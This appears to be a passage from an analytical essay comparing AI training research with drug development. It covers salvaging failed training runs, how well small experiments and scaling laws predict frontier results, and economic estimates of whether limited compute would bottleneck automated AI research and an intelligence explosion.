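A disappointing model still works, and its developer can use it in several ways, including distillation, in which a smaller and cheaper model learns from the outputs of a larger one. When Meta released the smaller Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it had used Behemoth to teach them, so Behemoth had been of some use before Meta began to delay it.

Another option is more post-training, which may fix a model that learned a lot in pretraining but is bad at using it. This can take much less compute than starting again. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, for example, took only about 5% as many chip-hours as V3 itself, though DeepSeek did not consider V3 a failure.

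Developers can also change the recipe partway through pretraining, as Meta did with Llama 3. The *K2-Horizon* team trained its largest model on 7 trillion tokens, decided to change the data mix, and continued training on 8 trillion tokens of the new mix instead of starting over. It kept the weights but discarded the optimiser's state, a running record of recent updates, and gradually brought the size of the updates back up over the first 1,000 steps of the second stage.

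Data and software also remain usable after a run fails. The same team trained four of its models on one collection of 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion of the tokens it trained on were synthetic, and reusing the data meant the team had to do much of the work of generating them only once. *GPT 4.5* quotes Tootoonchian as saying that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software as GPT-4. OpenAI could use its software improvements for later models, regardless of how customers felt about GPT-4.5. DeepSeek can also reuse its remedies for loss spikes.

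Not everything can be recovered from a failed run. More post-training won't make an oversized model cheap to run, and a serious flaw in the network's design may require starting over. The months of chip time are lost either way. Weights also lose value as better models appear, which now happens faster. Cotra and Denain find that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. A company that spends half a year rescuing a disappointing model may find that a new one would have been better.

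A drug company can recover less from a failed drug than an AI lab can from a failed training run, because it can't turn a disappointing drug into a good one with 5% more work. It keeps the safety data and can try the molecule against another disease. Pfizer developed sildenafil for angina, got weak results, and turned it into Viagra after men in the early trials reported erections as a side effect. But the company still has to run new Phase II and Phase III trials for the new use. If it changes the molecule instead, it has a new drug and must start again with preclinical tests.

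A failed trial can be more useful to everyone else than a failed training run. When a well-run trial finds that a drug hits its target but doesn't help patients, other companies have reason to doubt the target and can drop their own projects. AI companies usually keep their failed runs secret, so a rival may spend hundreds of millions of dollars repeating the mistake.

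## How well small experiments predict results at frontier scale

Small training runs can predict the pretraining loss of a model trained with thousands of times as much compute, as long as the recipe stays the same. They are less reliable for choosing between recipes, and often poor at predicting particular abilities. For some decisions, AI companies therefore have much better early tests than drug companies do. But small runs are least reliable for new methods, and finding new methods is a large part of what people hope automated researchers will do.

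### Forecasting loss

The main forecasting tool is the scaling law

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

Every tenfold increase in compute, C, multiplies the part of the loss above the floor E by the same fraction, 10^(−b).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that runs of 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP reach losses of 2.600, 2.394 and 2.231. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.206 and the second by 0.163, about 79% as much. If each further tenfold increase brings about 79% of the previous gain, the remaining gains add up to about 0.63, so E is about 1.60 and b is about 0.1. After four more tenfold increases, the loss at 10^25 FLOP should be about 1.85.

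Small errors matter a lot when extrapolating that far. If the third run had reached 2.221 instead of 2.231, the forecast from the same arithmetic would be about 1.76. On the original curve, getting from 1.85 to 1.76 would take more than fifty times as much compute.

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss. The company's 2023 technical report describes a curve fitted to models that used about 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the final run began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss matched closely. It measured loss on its internal code, which a researcher quoted in *GPT 4.5* says the company knows is not public. But companies have little reason to publish failed forecasts, as with unstable runs.

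Some forecasts have been wrong, at great expense. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, concluded from scaling laws that as compute grows, developers should increase model size much faster than training data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow at the same rate. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute. By then, several developers had trained large models on too little data. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), later work traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters and how to tune each model.

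Lourie and colleagues also tested how small the experiments can be. They fitted curves to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million. Whether this worked depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find a reliable scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

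Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The search is feasible because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Tuning takes patience more than compute, and AI agents could do it, so automation might make small experiments more accurate as well as more numerous.

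Even with thorough tuning, the curves were reliable only for models up to about ten times larger than those used for the fit. Beyond that, curves fitted to different samples of runs diverged, mainly because their estimates of E varied widely. Small runs contain little information about E because their losses are still far above it.

### Carrying settings up to large models

A company can try hundreds of learning rates on a tiny model but perhaps only one on its final run. If the best learning rate changes with model size, a good recipe can fail because the company picked the wrong one. Maximal update parametrisation, or µP, is a set of rules for adjusting the settings so that values tuned on a small model also work on a large one.

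*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains the principle that each update should change a layer's output by about the same amount, however wide the layer is. The output is a sum over the layer's inputs, so if the width doubles and each weight still moves as far as before, twice as many changes add up and the output moves twice as far. Adam, a standard training method, moves every weight by a similar amount, so the learning rate in the wider layers should be halved to compensate. A model sixteen times as wide needs one-sixteenth of the learning rate in those layers.

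Greg Yang and colleagues, who developed µP, demonstrated it in 2022 on a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They tuned a 40-million-parameter model, transferred the settings to the larger one, and got better results than OpenAI had published for GPT-3 at that size. The tuning took about 7% as much compute as the pretraining.

The theory behind µP describes infinitely wide networks, and real networks deviate from it. Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate could still drift with width for some newer training methods, though further corrections mostly fixed this. Other settings need their own rules. µP can help a company get the best results from a recipe at large scale, but it can't show whether that recipe is the right one.

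### Whether a better method stays better

Researchers have to compare a new method with the old one at several model sizes to find out whether the new method's advantage lasts as models grow. They have done this most carefully for optimizers, the rules for updating a model's parameters after each batch of data. The usual choice is AdamW, and many papers have reported alternatives that are up to twice as fast.

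Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately and measured its speed-up by how much more data AdamW needed to reach the same loss. The largest speed-up was 1.4 times, on the smallest models. At 1.2 billion parameters the best optimizers were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and their average benchmark score was no better. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon, one of the best alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

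Much of the advantage over AdamW reported in earlier papers came from a poorly tuned baseline. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make training twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A drug trial would exaggerate a new drug's benefit in the same way if it compared the drug with too low a dose of the old one.

They also found that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse late in training, as the learning rate fell. Stopping runs early to save compute can therefore lead to choosing the wrong method. This is a risk for automated systems such as ImproveAnyTask, which tests its changes on short training runs.

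Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, found that Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they used µP and suitable rules for scaling the other settings. When they scaled the settings incorrectly, the advantage soon vanished. They suspect that poor settings explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies.

The dispute is hard to settle because the differences in loss are so small. Qiu and colleagues note that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. By the same conversion, the gap between a speed-up of 1.4 and one of 1.1 is only about 1.2% in loss. Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings for their largest models from smaller ones. When they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, at the lowest ratio of data to parameters, the predicted settings gave a loss at most 0.003 above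 the best one found, which is roughly a tenth of the gap. Errors in Muon's settings would have to raise its loss by much more than that to explain the whole decline in speed-up, but the team didn't run the same check on them.

Before either study came out, Moonshot had used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. The company evidently thought Muon was worth using at that scale, but nobody has published a matching run with AdamW, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

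#### Methods that help only at large scale

The opposite pattern, in which a method's advantage grows with scale, may have mattered more in the history of AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of algorithmic progress (improvements in method that give the same performance for less compute). Some improvements shift the whole line on a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, so they help equally at every scale. Others make the line steeper, so their benefit grows with compute.

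In a scaling law, a steeper line means a larger exponent b, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out. Let G be the number of times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old exponent is b₁, the new one is b₂, and E is the same for both, then

G(C) = G₀ × (C/C₀)^(b₂/b₁ − 1)

where G₀ is the gain measured at compute C₀. Suppose b₁ is 0.05 and b₂ is 0.0555, only 11% larger. A method with a gain of 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP would then have a gain of 3.9 times at 10^25 FLOP, close to Davidson's made-up figures for mixture of experts. At 10^18 FLOP, though, G would be 0.66, so the new method would be worse than the old one.

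Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most past progress was of this kind. An earlier estimate implied that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations one at a time from small models, those innovations accounted for less than a factor of ten of that gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of ten.

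They then compared scaling laws for transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The two had different exponents, so the transformer's advantage grew with compute. With this effect included, the team could explain a roughly 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. The benefits of many other innovations depended little on scale.

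This matters for automated research because small experiments would have undervalued the most important improvement of the period. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the gains from such methods can look modest at small scale, so developers may not recognise them without using a lot of compute. They also expect algorithmic progress to slow if compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until developers have enough training compute to use them.

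The evidence is mixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of published models, found that changes in the exponents had contributed very little to progress. Published models differ in many ways at once, so controlled experiments are probably better evidence. But Gundlach and colleagues could not train LSTMs at frontier scale, so they estimated the gain there by extrapolating from smaller models. If the exponents they measured were slightly wrong, the estimate could be far off.

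Testing a method at several model sizes makes it easier to spot an advantage that grows with scale. Lourie and colleagues used this approach to test whether a transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a workable range, should go before or after each main step. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on putting them before. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with models of 4 million to 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

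The team still had to use judgment to choose between the designs. When they fitted a separate value of E for each design, the curves predicted that the rejected design would do better at larger scales. When they assumed a common value, the accepted design stayed ahead. They preferred the accepted design partly because it was easier to tune at every size. They also already knew which design the field had chosen, so their result is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

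### Choosing training data

Companies also use small models to decide what data to train on. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often this leads to the right choice. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three random starting points each time, for a total of 1,050 models. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better in small models also did better at a billion parameters, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

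Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for larger models about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The small models took roughly a fiftieth of the compute. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions would be wrong, though mistakes between nearly equal datasets do little harm.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results from several model sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking datasets at a single size. A fitted law can predict that one dataset will overtake another at a larger size, which a single-size ranking can't, but the extra information about trends seems to have been too noisy to help.

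Prediction accuracy depended heavily on the benchmark. Small models could predict the ranking on one set of easy science questions with 100,000 times less compute than the target run. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, even partly trained versions of the target models predicted the ranking barely better than guessing.

Small models solve almost no programming problems, so counting their correct answers gives little information. When the team instead measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answer, the team's predictions for two programming benchmarks went from nearly useless to about 80% accurate. The same change didn't improve predictions of accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

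Chance also affects the results. At a billion parameters, runs that differed only in their random starting point typically varied by as much as two percentage points on most benchmarks for some datasets. Automated research could make this problem worse. If an AI tests 1,000 useless changes and the noise has a standard deviation of two points, the best of them will typically look more than six points better than the original. Repeating the most promising experiments would expose most of these false successes with little compute, but repeating them at the same size wouldn't show whether a real improvement will last at larger scale.

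Nobody outside the companies knows whether the 80% figure holds at the frontier. Llama 3's largest model used over 50,000 times as much compute as the target models in *DataDecide*. Repeating the comparison with runs as expensive as GPT-4.5's would mean training three models on each of the 25 datasets, at about $390 million a run, or $29 billion in total. Companies also choose between datasets they have already refined, and these may differ less than the 25 in the study, which would make the choice harder.

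### From loss to abilities

A company that can forecast a model's loss still has to predict what the model will be able to do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how performance on specific tasks changes as pretraining loss falls. Only 39% of cases closely followed a linear trend after the usual mathematical transformations. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as setting up the test differently, could completely change the trend.

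One reason is that an ability can depend on many small steps. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 70% of the time will solve the whole problem only about 3% of the time. That rises to about 11% at 80% per step, 35% at 90%, and 60% at 95%. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the ability, and a company that measured only complete solutions in small models would see almost no sign of that progress.

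Some trends even reverse at larger scale. GPT-4's technical report describes a test in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, whatever the outcome. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this test, so a forecast based on that trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it got nearly everything right.

OpenAI used models with about 1,000 times less compute to forecast GPT-4's performance on a set of short programming problems, and did so fairly well. It left out the 15 hardest problems and grouped the rest by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. Researchers can evidently make some abilities predictable by choosing problems and measures carefully, but they have to know in advance which abilities they care about.

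Loss is a better guide to ability when the training data stays the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues cite research showing that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, even if their designs differ. A researcher can therefore compare two network designs by loss alone, without predicting any specific ability. Because equal loss doesn't imply similar abilities when the data changes, Lourie and colleagues limit their advice to experiments on the model itself.

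Post-training weakens the link further. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but says it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

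Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, puts more weight on pretraining. He argues that most other methods make use of intelligence that the model gains by learning to predict a large body of data. Both views can be right, since a model may need good pretraining before later training can do much with it. Even so, Kaplan's figures show that a company could predict pretraining loss perfectly and still misjudge which of two finished models will be more capable.

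### Reinforcement learning

Researchers have much less experience forecasting the results of reinforcement learning than those of pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) to study such forecasts. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems and tracked its pass rate, the share of correct attempts on problems held out of training.

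A pass rate can't rise above 100%, so they used an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling it approaches with more training. C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

The forecasts for the best recipe were accurate. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely matched its results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, the first 16,000 GPU-hours were enough to forecast results up to 45,000. Three repetitions of a smaller run suggested a margin of error of about two percentage points for the ceiling.

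The curve also shows why short tests can mislead. Take two invented recipes that both start with a pass rate of 20%, with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from 20% to that ceiling in 2,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% but takes 5,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the first recipe leads 35% to 31%. The second overtakes it at 7,000 GPU-hours and leads 58% to 49% by 100,000.

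Khatri and colleagues found that smaller batches of problems and shorter answers gave faster early progress but lower ceilings. Many popular refinements changed only how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Others raised the ceiling. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer lifted it from 52% to 61% in one set of experiments. A company can use the fitted curve to tell these two kinds of improvement apart before it pays for a full run.

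These forecasts used the early part of a run to predict that same run's results at two or three times the compute, whereas GPT-4's predicted results at 10,000 times the compute. The closest equivalent in a drug trial would be an interim analysis of the first patients, not an animal test. The early results could let a company stop a bad run, but only after it had started the run at full model size.

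Tests can also be too short to show that a recipe is unstable. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, some recipes became unstable after about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The team also left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of its fits because the early results were erratic. The study covered mathematics and, in one experiment, mathematics and programming together. Leading companies train on a much wider range of tasks, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments. It is not publicly known whether the same curves work for such a mixture.

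### How this compares with preclinical tests

The table shows how far in scale each kind of prediction was extrapolated. The optimizer row compares Wen and colleagues' smallest and largest models at the same ratio of data to parameters.

| What the small test predicted | How much less compute it used | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's pretraining loss | about 10,000 times | Close match |
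| GPT-4's results on most of a programming test | about 1,000 times | Mostly close |
| A new optimizer's speed-up | about 85 times | 1.4 times in the small model, 1.1 in the large one |
| The better of two datasets | about 50 times | Right about 80% of the time |
| Pass rate later in a reinforcement learning run | 2 to 3 times | Close match |

Small experiments predict the loss of larger runs well when the training recipe is fixed, and many hyperparameters also transfer if researchers use rules such as µP. Small experiments rank new methods and datasets less reliably, even over much smaller increases in scale. Specific abilities vary so much in predictability that an accurate forecast for one is little evidence that a forecast for another will be accurate.

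Animal tests are also usually better at predicting whether a drug will harm people than whether it will work. In 2000, Olson and colleagues studied 150 drugs that had harmed people and found that animal tests had predicted 71% of the harms. That figure doesn't account for false alarms, because the sample contained no drugs that were toxic only in animals. In Chancellor's recent figures, only 28% of Phase II projects advanced, although nearly all of the drugs had looked promising in preclinical tests.

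Drug developers have one rough equivalent of a scaling law. To choose a safe first dose for people, they can convert an animal dose with a standard formula based on body size, which for a mouse means dividing the dose per kilogram by about 12. But this only helps them estimate how much of the drug a person can tolerate. No known curve relates a drug's benefit in mice to its benefit in patients, and larger animals are not simply intermediate points between the two. A drug that cures every mouse can still fail in people because the human disease has a different cause.

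A small language model and a large one trained with the same recipe differ mainly in size, and researchers can train as many sizes in between as their budget allows. If results start to depart from the trend set by smaller models, researchers can find out at a tenth of the final scale, before committing to the full run. A drug company can't move from testing in mice to testing in people in similarly gradual steps.

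AI researchers can also measure how good their early tests are. *DataDecide* trained larger models on all 25 datasets, including those that had done badly in small models. Drug companies rarely test rejected candidates in people, so they can't make the same comparison. Under the bell-curve assumptions of Scannell and Bosley's model, choosing correctly 80% of the time corresponds to a predictive validity of about 0.8. That is high, but it comes from comparing fairly small models across a fiftyfold gap in compute.

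In economic models of AI research, the extrapolation factor is the number of times smaller than a frontier run an experiment can be and still give a usable answer. The larger the factor, the less a company's experiments cost. For a $400 million final run, an experiment that uses 10,000 times less compute costs about $40,000, while one that uses 50 times less costs $8 million. OpenAI's other development spending in 2024, about $4.5 billion, could have paid for more than 100,000 of the $40,000 experiments or about 560 of the $8 million ones.

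## Economic estimates of how far large experiments limit AI research

If a company had unlimited AI researchers but no more chips than it has today, how much faster its research would go would depend largely on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough AI labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute, but if it is below 1, the fixed supply limits research speed however much labour is added.

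The first attempt to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies put it at about 2.6 when the calculation used all research compute, but at about zero when it used the number of near-frontier experiments that this compute could support. The second estimate, which would make large runs a bottleneck much like clinical trials, comes from data in which the number of experiments is assumed to be constant.

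### How fixed compute can limit research

Economists usually describe the problem with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES for short. It turns compute K and labour L into research output F:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters relative to labour. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Output then approaches γ^(1/ρ) × K, which depends only on compute.

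If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1. With equal weights on both inputs, and K and L both starting at 1, output is also 1. Ten times as much labour raises output to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. A thousand times as much raises it to 1.998, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ, with compute held fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
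|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | about 320,000 | none |

The first row matches the drug company that can afford only ten large trials a year, however many candidates its laboratories produce. In the row for σ = 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, every tenfold increase in labour multiplies output by 3.2. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes something similar for labour and compute.

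The ceiling also depends on γ, the weight on compute. With σ at 0.7, raising γ from a half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 5 to 2.6.

A ceiling on output at any one time doesn't by itself rule out a software intelligence explosion, because better algorithms might also make later discoveries easier. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two effects in one equation. If A is the quality of a company's algorithms, its rate of improvement is

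dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant and φ measures how past progress affects the next discovery. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that better algorithms let a company run more copies on the same chips, so AI labour grows in proportion to A. The last column of the next table uses invented values: φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5.

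| σ | Condition for explosive progress | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, so it happens |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.8, so it doesn't |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.4, so it doesn't |

Whitfill and Wu cite earlier research by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho as showing that φ + λ might exceed 1, though the evidence is mixed. They consider φ > 1 implausible because it would mean that even a fixed team of humans could produce explosive progress. So in their model, an explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 but not if it is below.

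### What companies' spending suggests

Nobody has a good direct measure of research output, so Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from what companies buy. A company that wants to keep costs down will use more of an input when it becomes relatively cheaper. If w is the wage, r is the price of compute and H is the number of human researchers, the CES formula implies

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

So if compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, compute per researcher should rise by about σ%.

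They collected data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Their tables report 27 observations, one per company per year, though the years they list add up to 25. Headcounts came from the data firm PitchBook and included staff outside research. Wages came from financial statements where possible and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. Compute prices were the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

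Research compute was the hardest figure to find. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute by applying that ratio to every company in every year, using training compute from Epoch AI's database of published models.

Their first regression compared each company with itself over time and gave a σ of 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not put a ceiling on automated research.

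But an experiment that was informative for GPT-2 may be too small to be informative for a much larger model. The second regression therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

Here x is the extrapolation factor. If research compute equals training compute and x is 1,000, a company can run 1,000 useful experiments, each a thousandth the size of a frontier run. If research compute is a third of training compute, as reported for OpenAI, it can run 333. If frontier runs then grow tenfold while research compute only doubles, E falls to 67. Better algorithms don't raise E, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for frontier runs by the same proportion.

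With E in place of K, the equation becomes

ln(research compute / H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute) + constant

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

A made-up example shows how one history can produce both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company starts using 380 times as much of it per researcher. If it does so because compute is cheaper, σ is 2.58, because 10^2.58 is about 380. But suppose the compute used in each frontier run also grew 380-fold. The company then runs the same number of near-frontier experiments per researcher as before, although each costs 38 times as much relative to wages. Since the higher relative cost hasn't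 reduced the number of experiments per researcher, the implied σ is zero.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different data and methods:

| Version | Observations | σ with all research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
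| Different compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the fifth row is an exception. Calculating compute prices differently puts the first estimate below 1, which implies a ceiling, though a high one: at equal weights, it is about 325 times the starting speed.

The second estimate is always close to zero or negative, but it is imprecise. When Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the underlying data, a standard 95% interval extends to about 0.7. At that value, unlimited labour could still make research about five times faster.

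### Why the second estimate is weak

Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute, so E equals x/3 for every company in every year. DeepMind in 2014, for example, has the same number of near-frontier experiments as OpenAI in 2024. Because that number never varies, a regression can hardly show how companies trade off experiments against researchers. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this and warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot.

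The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation. The left side is supposed to be research compute per researcher, but in the data it is training compute divided by three times the headcount. This helps explain why the regression accounts for 98% of the variation, and it leaves prices to explain little except headcount. An estimate of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, the number of staff hardly depended on how expensive they were relative to chips. That may be because researchers can't replace large experiments, but it may also be because companies racing to build the best model hired every good researcher they could find, whatever the price of chips.

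This also weakens an argument for the second version. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ, yet σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. But with data constructed this way, training compute would take over much of the explanatory power whichever version was right.

Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one-third is also very different from the spending shares that Denain and Wu estimated. By their estimates, OpenAI's other development compute in 2024 cost 9.4 times as much as its final runs, compared with 7.1 times for Z.ai and 3.4 times for MiniMax.

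Most of the gap comes from using "training compute" in two senses. The $3 billion that OpenAI's documents listed as training compute for 2024 evidently covered far more than the final runs of released models, which Denain and Wu put at about $480 million. The rest may have included trial runs and models that OpenAI never released. Whitfill and Wu took their ratio from this broad category but applied it to Epoch AI's data on published models, which is much closer to covering final runs alone. Applying the one-third ratio to $480 million gives $160 million, whereas Denain and Wu's estimate leaves about $4.5 billion for everything other than final runs.

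If the ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, the regression's constant would absorb the error. The estimate is at risk if the true ratio has changed over time, and outsiders have no reliable series for any of the four companies. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill, Wu and seven other researchers ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models that help with research. Even one company's figures for several years would allow a much better test.

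Other economists have so far used the result cautiously. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites it to support the claim that compute for experiments "could be a strong complement" to labour, and leaves a full account of compute to later research.

### If AI learns more from small runs

In the second regression, the extrapolation factor x appears only in the constant, so as long as x stays the same, its size doesn't affect the estimate of σ or the conditions for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu state this and give the example of AI that is no better than humans at extrapolating.

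If AI were better at it, x would rise, and a company could run more useful experiments on the same chips. A company whose progress depends on near-frontier experiments could then speed up its research in proportion, even with σ at zero. Raising x from 100 to 1,000 would allow ten times as many experiments and up to ten times the research output, if the company also had ten times the labour. The drug company would benefit similarly if it could run a hundred equally informative trials for the price of ten.

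An explosion would require x to keep rising as algorithms improve. Suppose x grows in proportion to A^κ, with κ between 0 and 1. When σ is below 1, the number of experiments eventually determines research output, so the condition for explosive progress changes from φ > 1 to φ + κλ > 1. With the invented values φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, κ would have to exceed 0.75, which means each doubling of algorithm quality would have to raise x by more than about 68%.

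Whitfill and Wu run two regressions with opposite assumptions about x. The first assumes that experiments of a fixed size stay informative however large frontier models become, so x grows in step with frontier runs and only total research compute matters. The second holds x fixed, so experiments have to grow as fast as frontier runs. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and it differs from one kind of decision to another.

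A single value of x also hides which decisions use the most compute. Small runs have forecast the pretraining loss of runs with 10,000 times their compute, but when they were used to compare datasets, they were right only about 80% of the time across a fiftyfold gap. If a company needed one experiment of each kind for every idea, the dataset comparison would take 99.5% of the compute, because it would run at 1/50 of full scale rather than 1/10,000. Better extrapolation would therefore help little unless it improved dataset comparisons.

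Growth in frontier runs could even reduce x for methods whose advantage grows with scale, such as the transformer. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses what such methods mean for automated researchers with small experiment budgets.

### The argument over compute bottlenecks

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI companies, sceptics used estimates from other industries. Economists have estimated a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI, quoted by Tom Davidson of Forethought in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argued that if AI research were similar, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

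Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide to automated AI research. The studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while automation could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also tend to measure the short-term effect of extra workers. Estimates of σ are higher over longer periods, when firms can reorganise around the input they have most of. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise in this way within days or weeks.

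The studies also count workers without allowing for them to become smarter or think faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The sample is very small, but if the guess is even roughly right, counting automated researchers as extra average humans understates what they could do.

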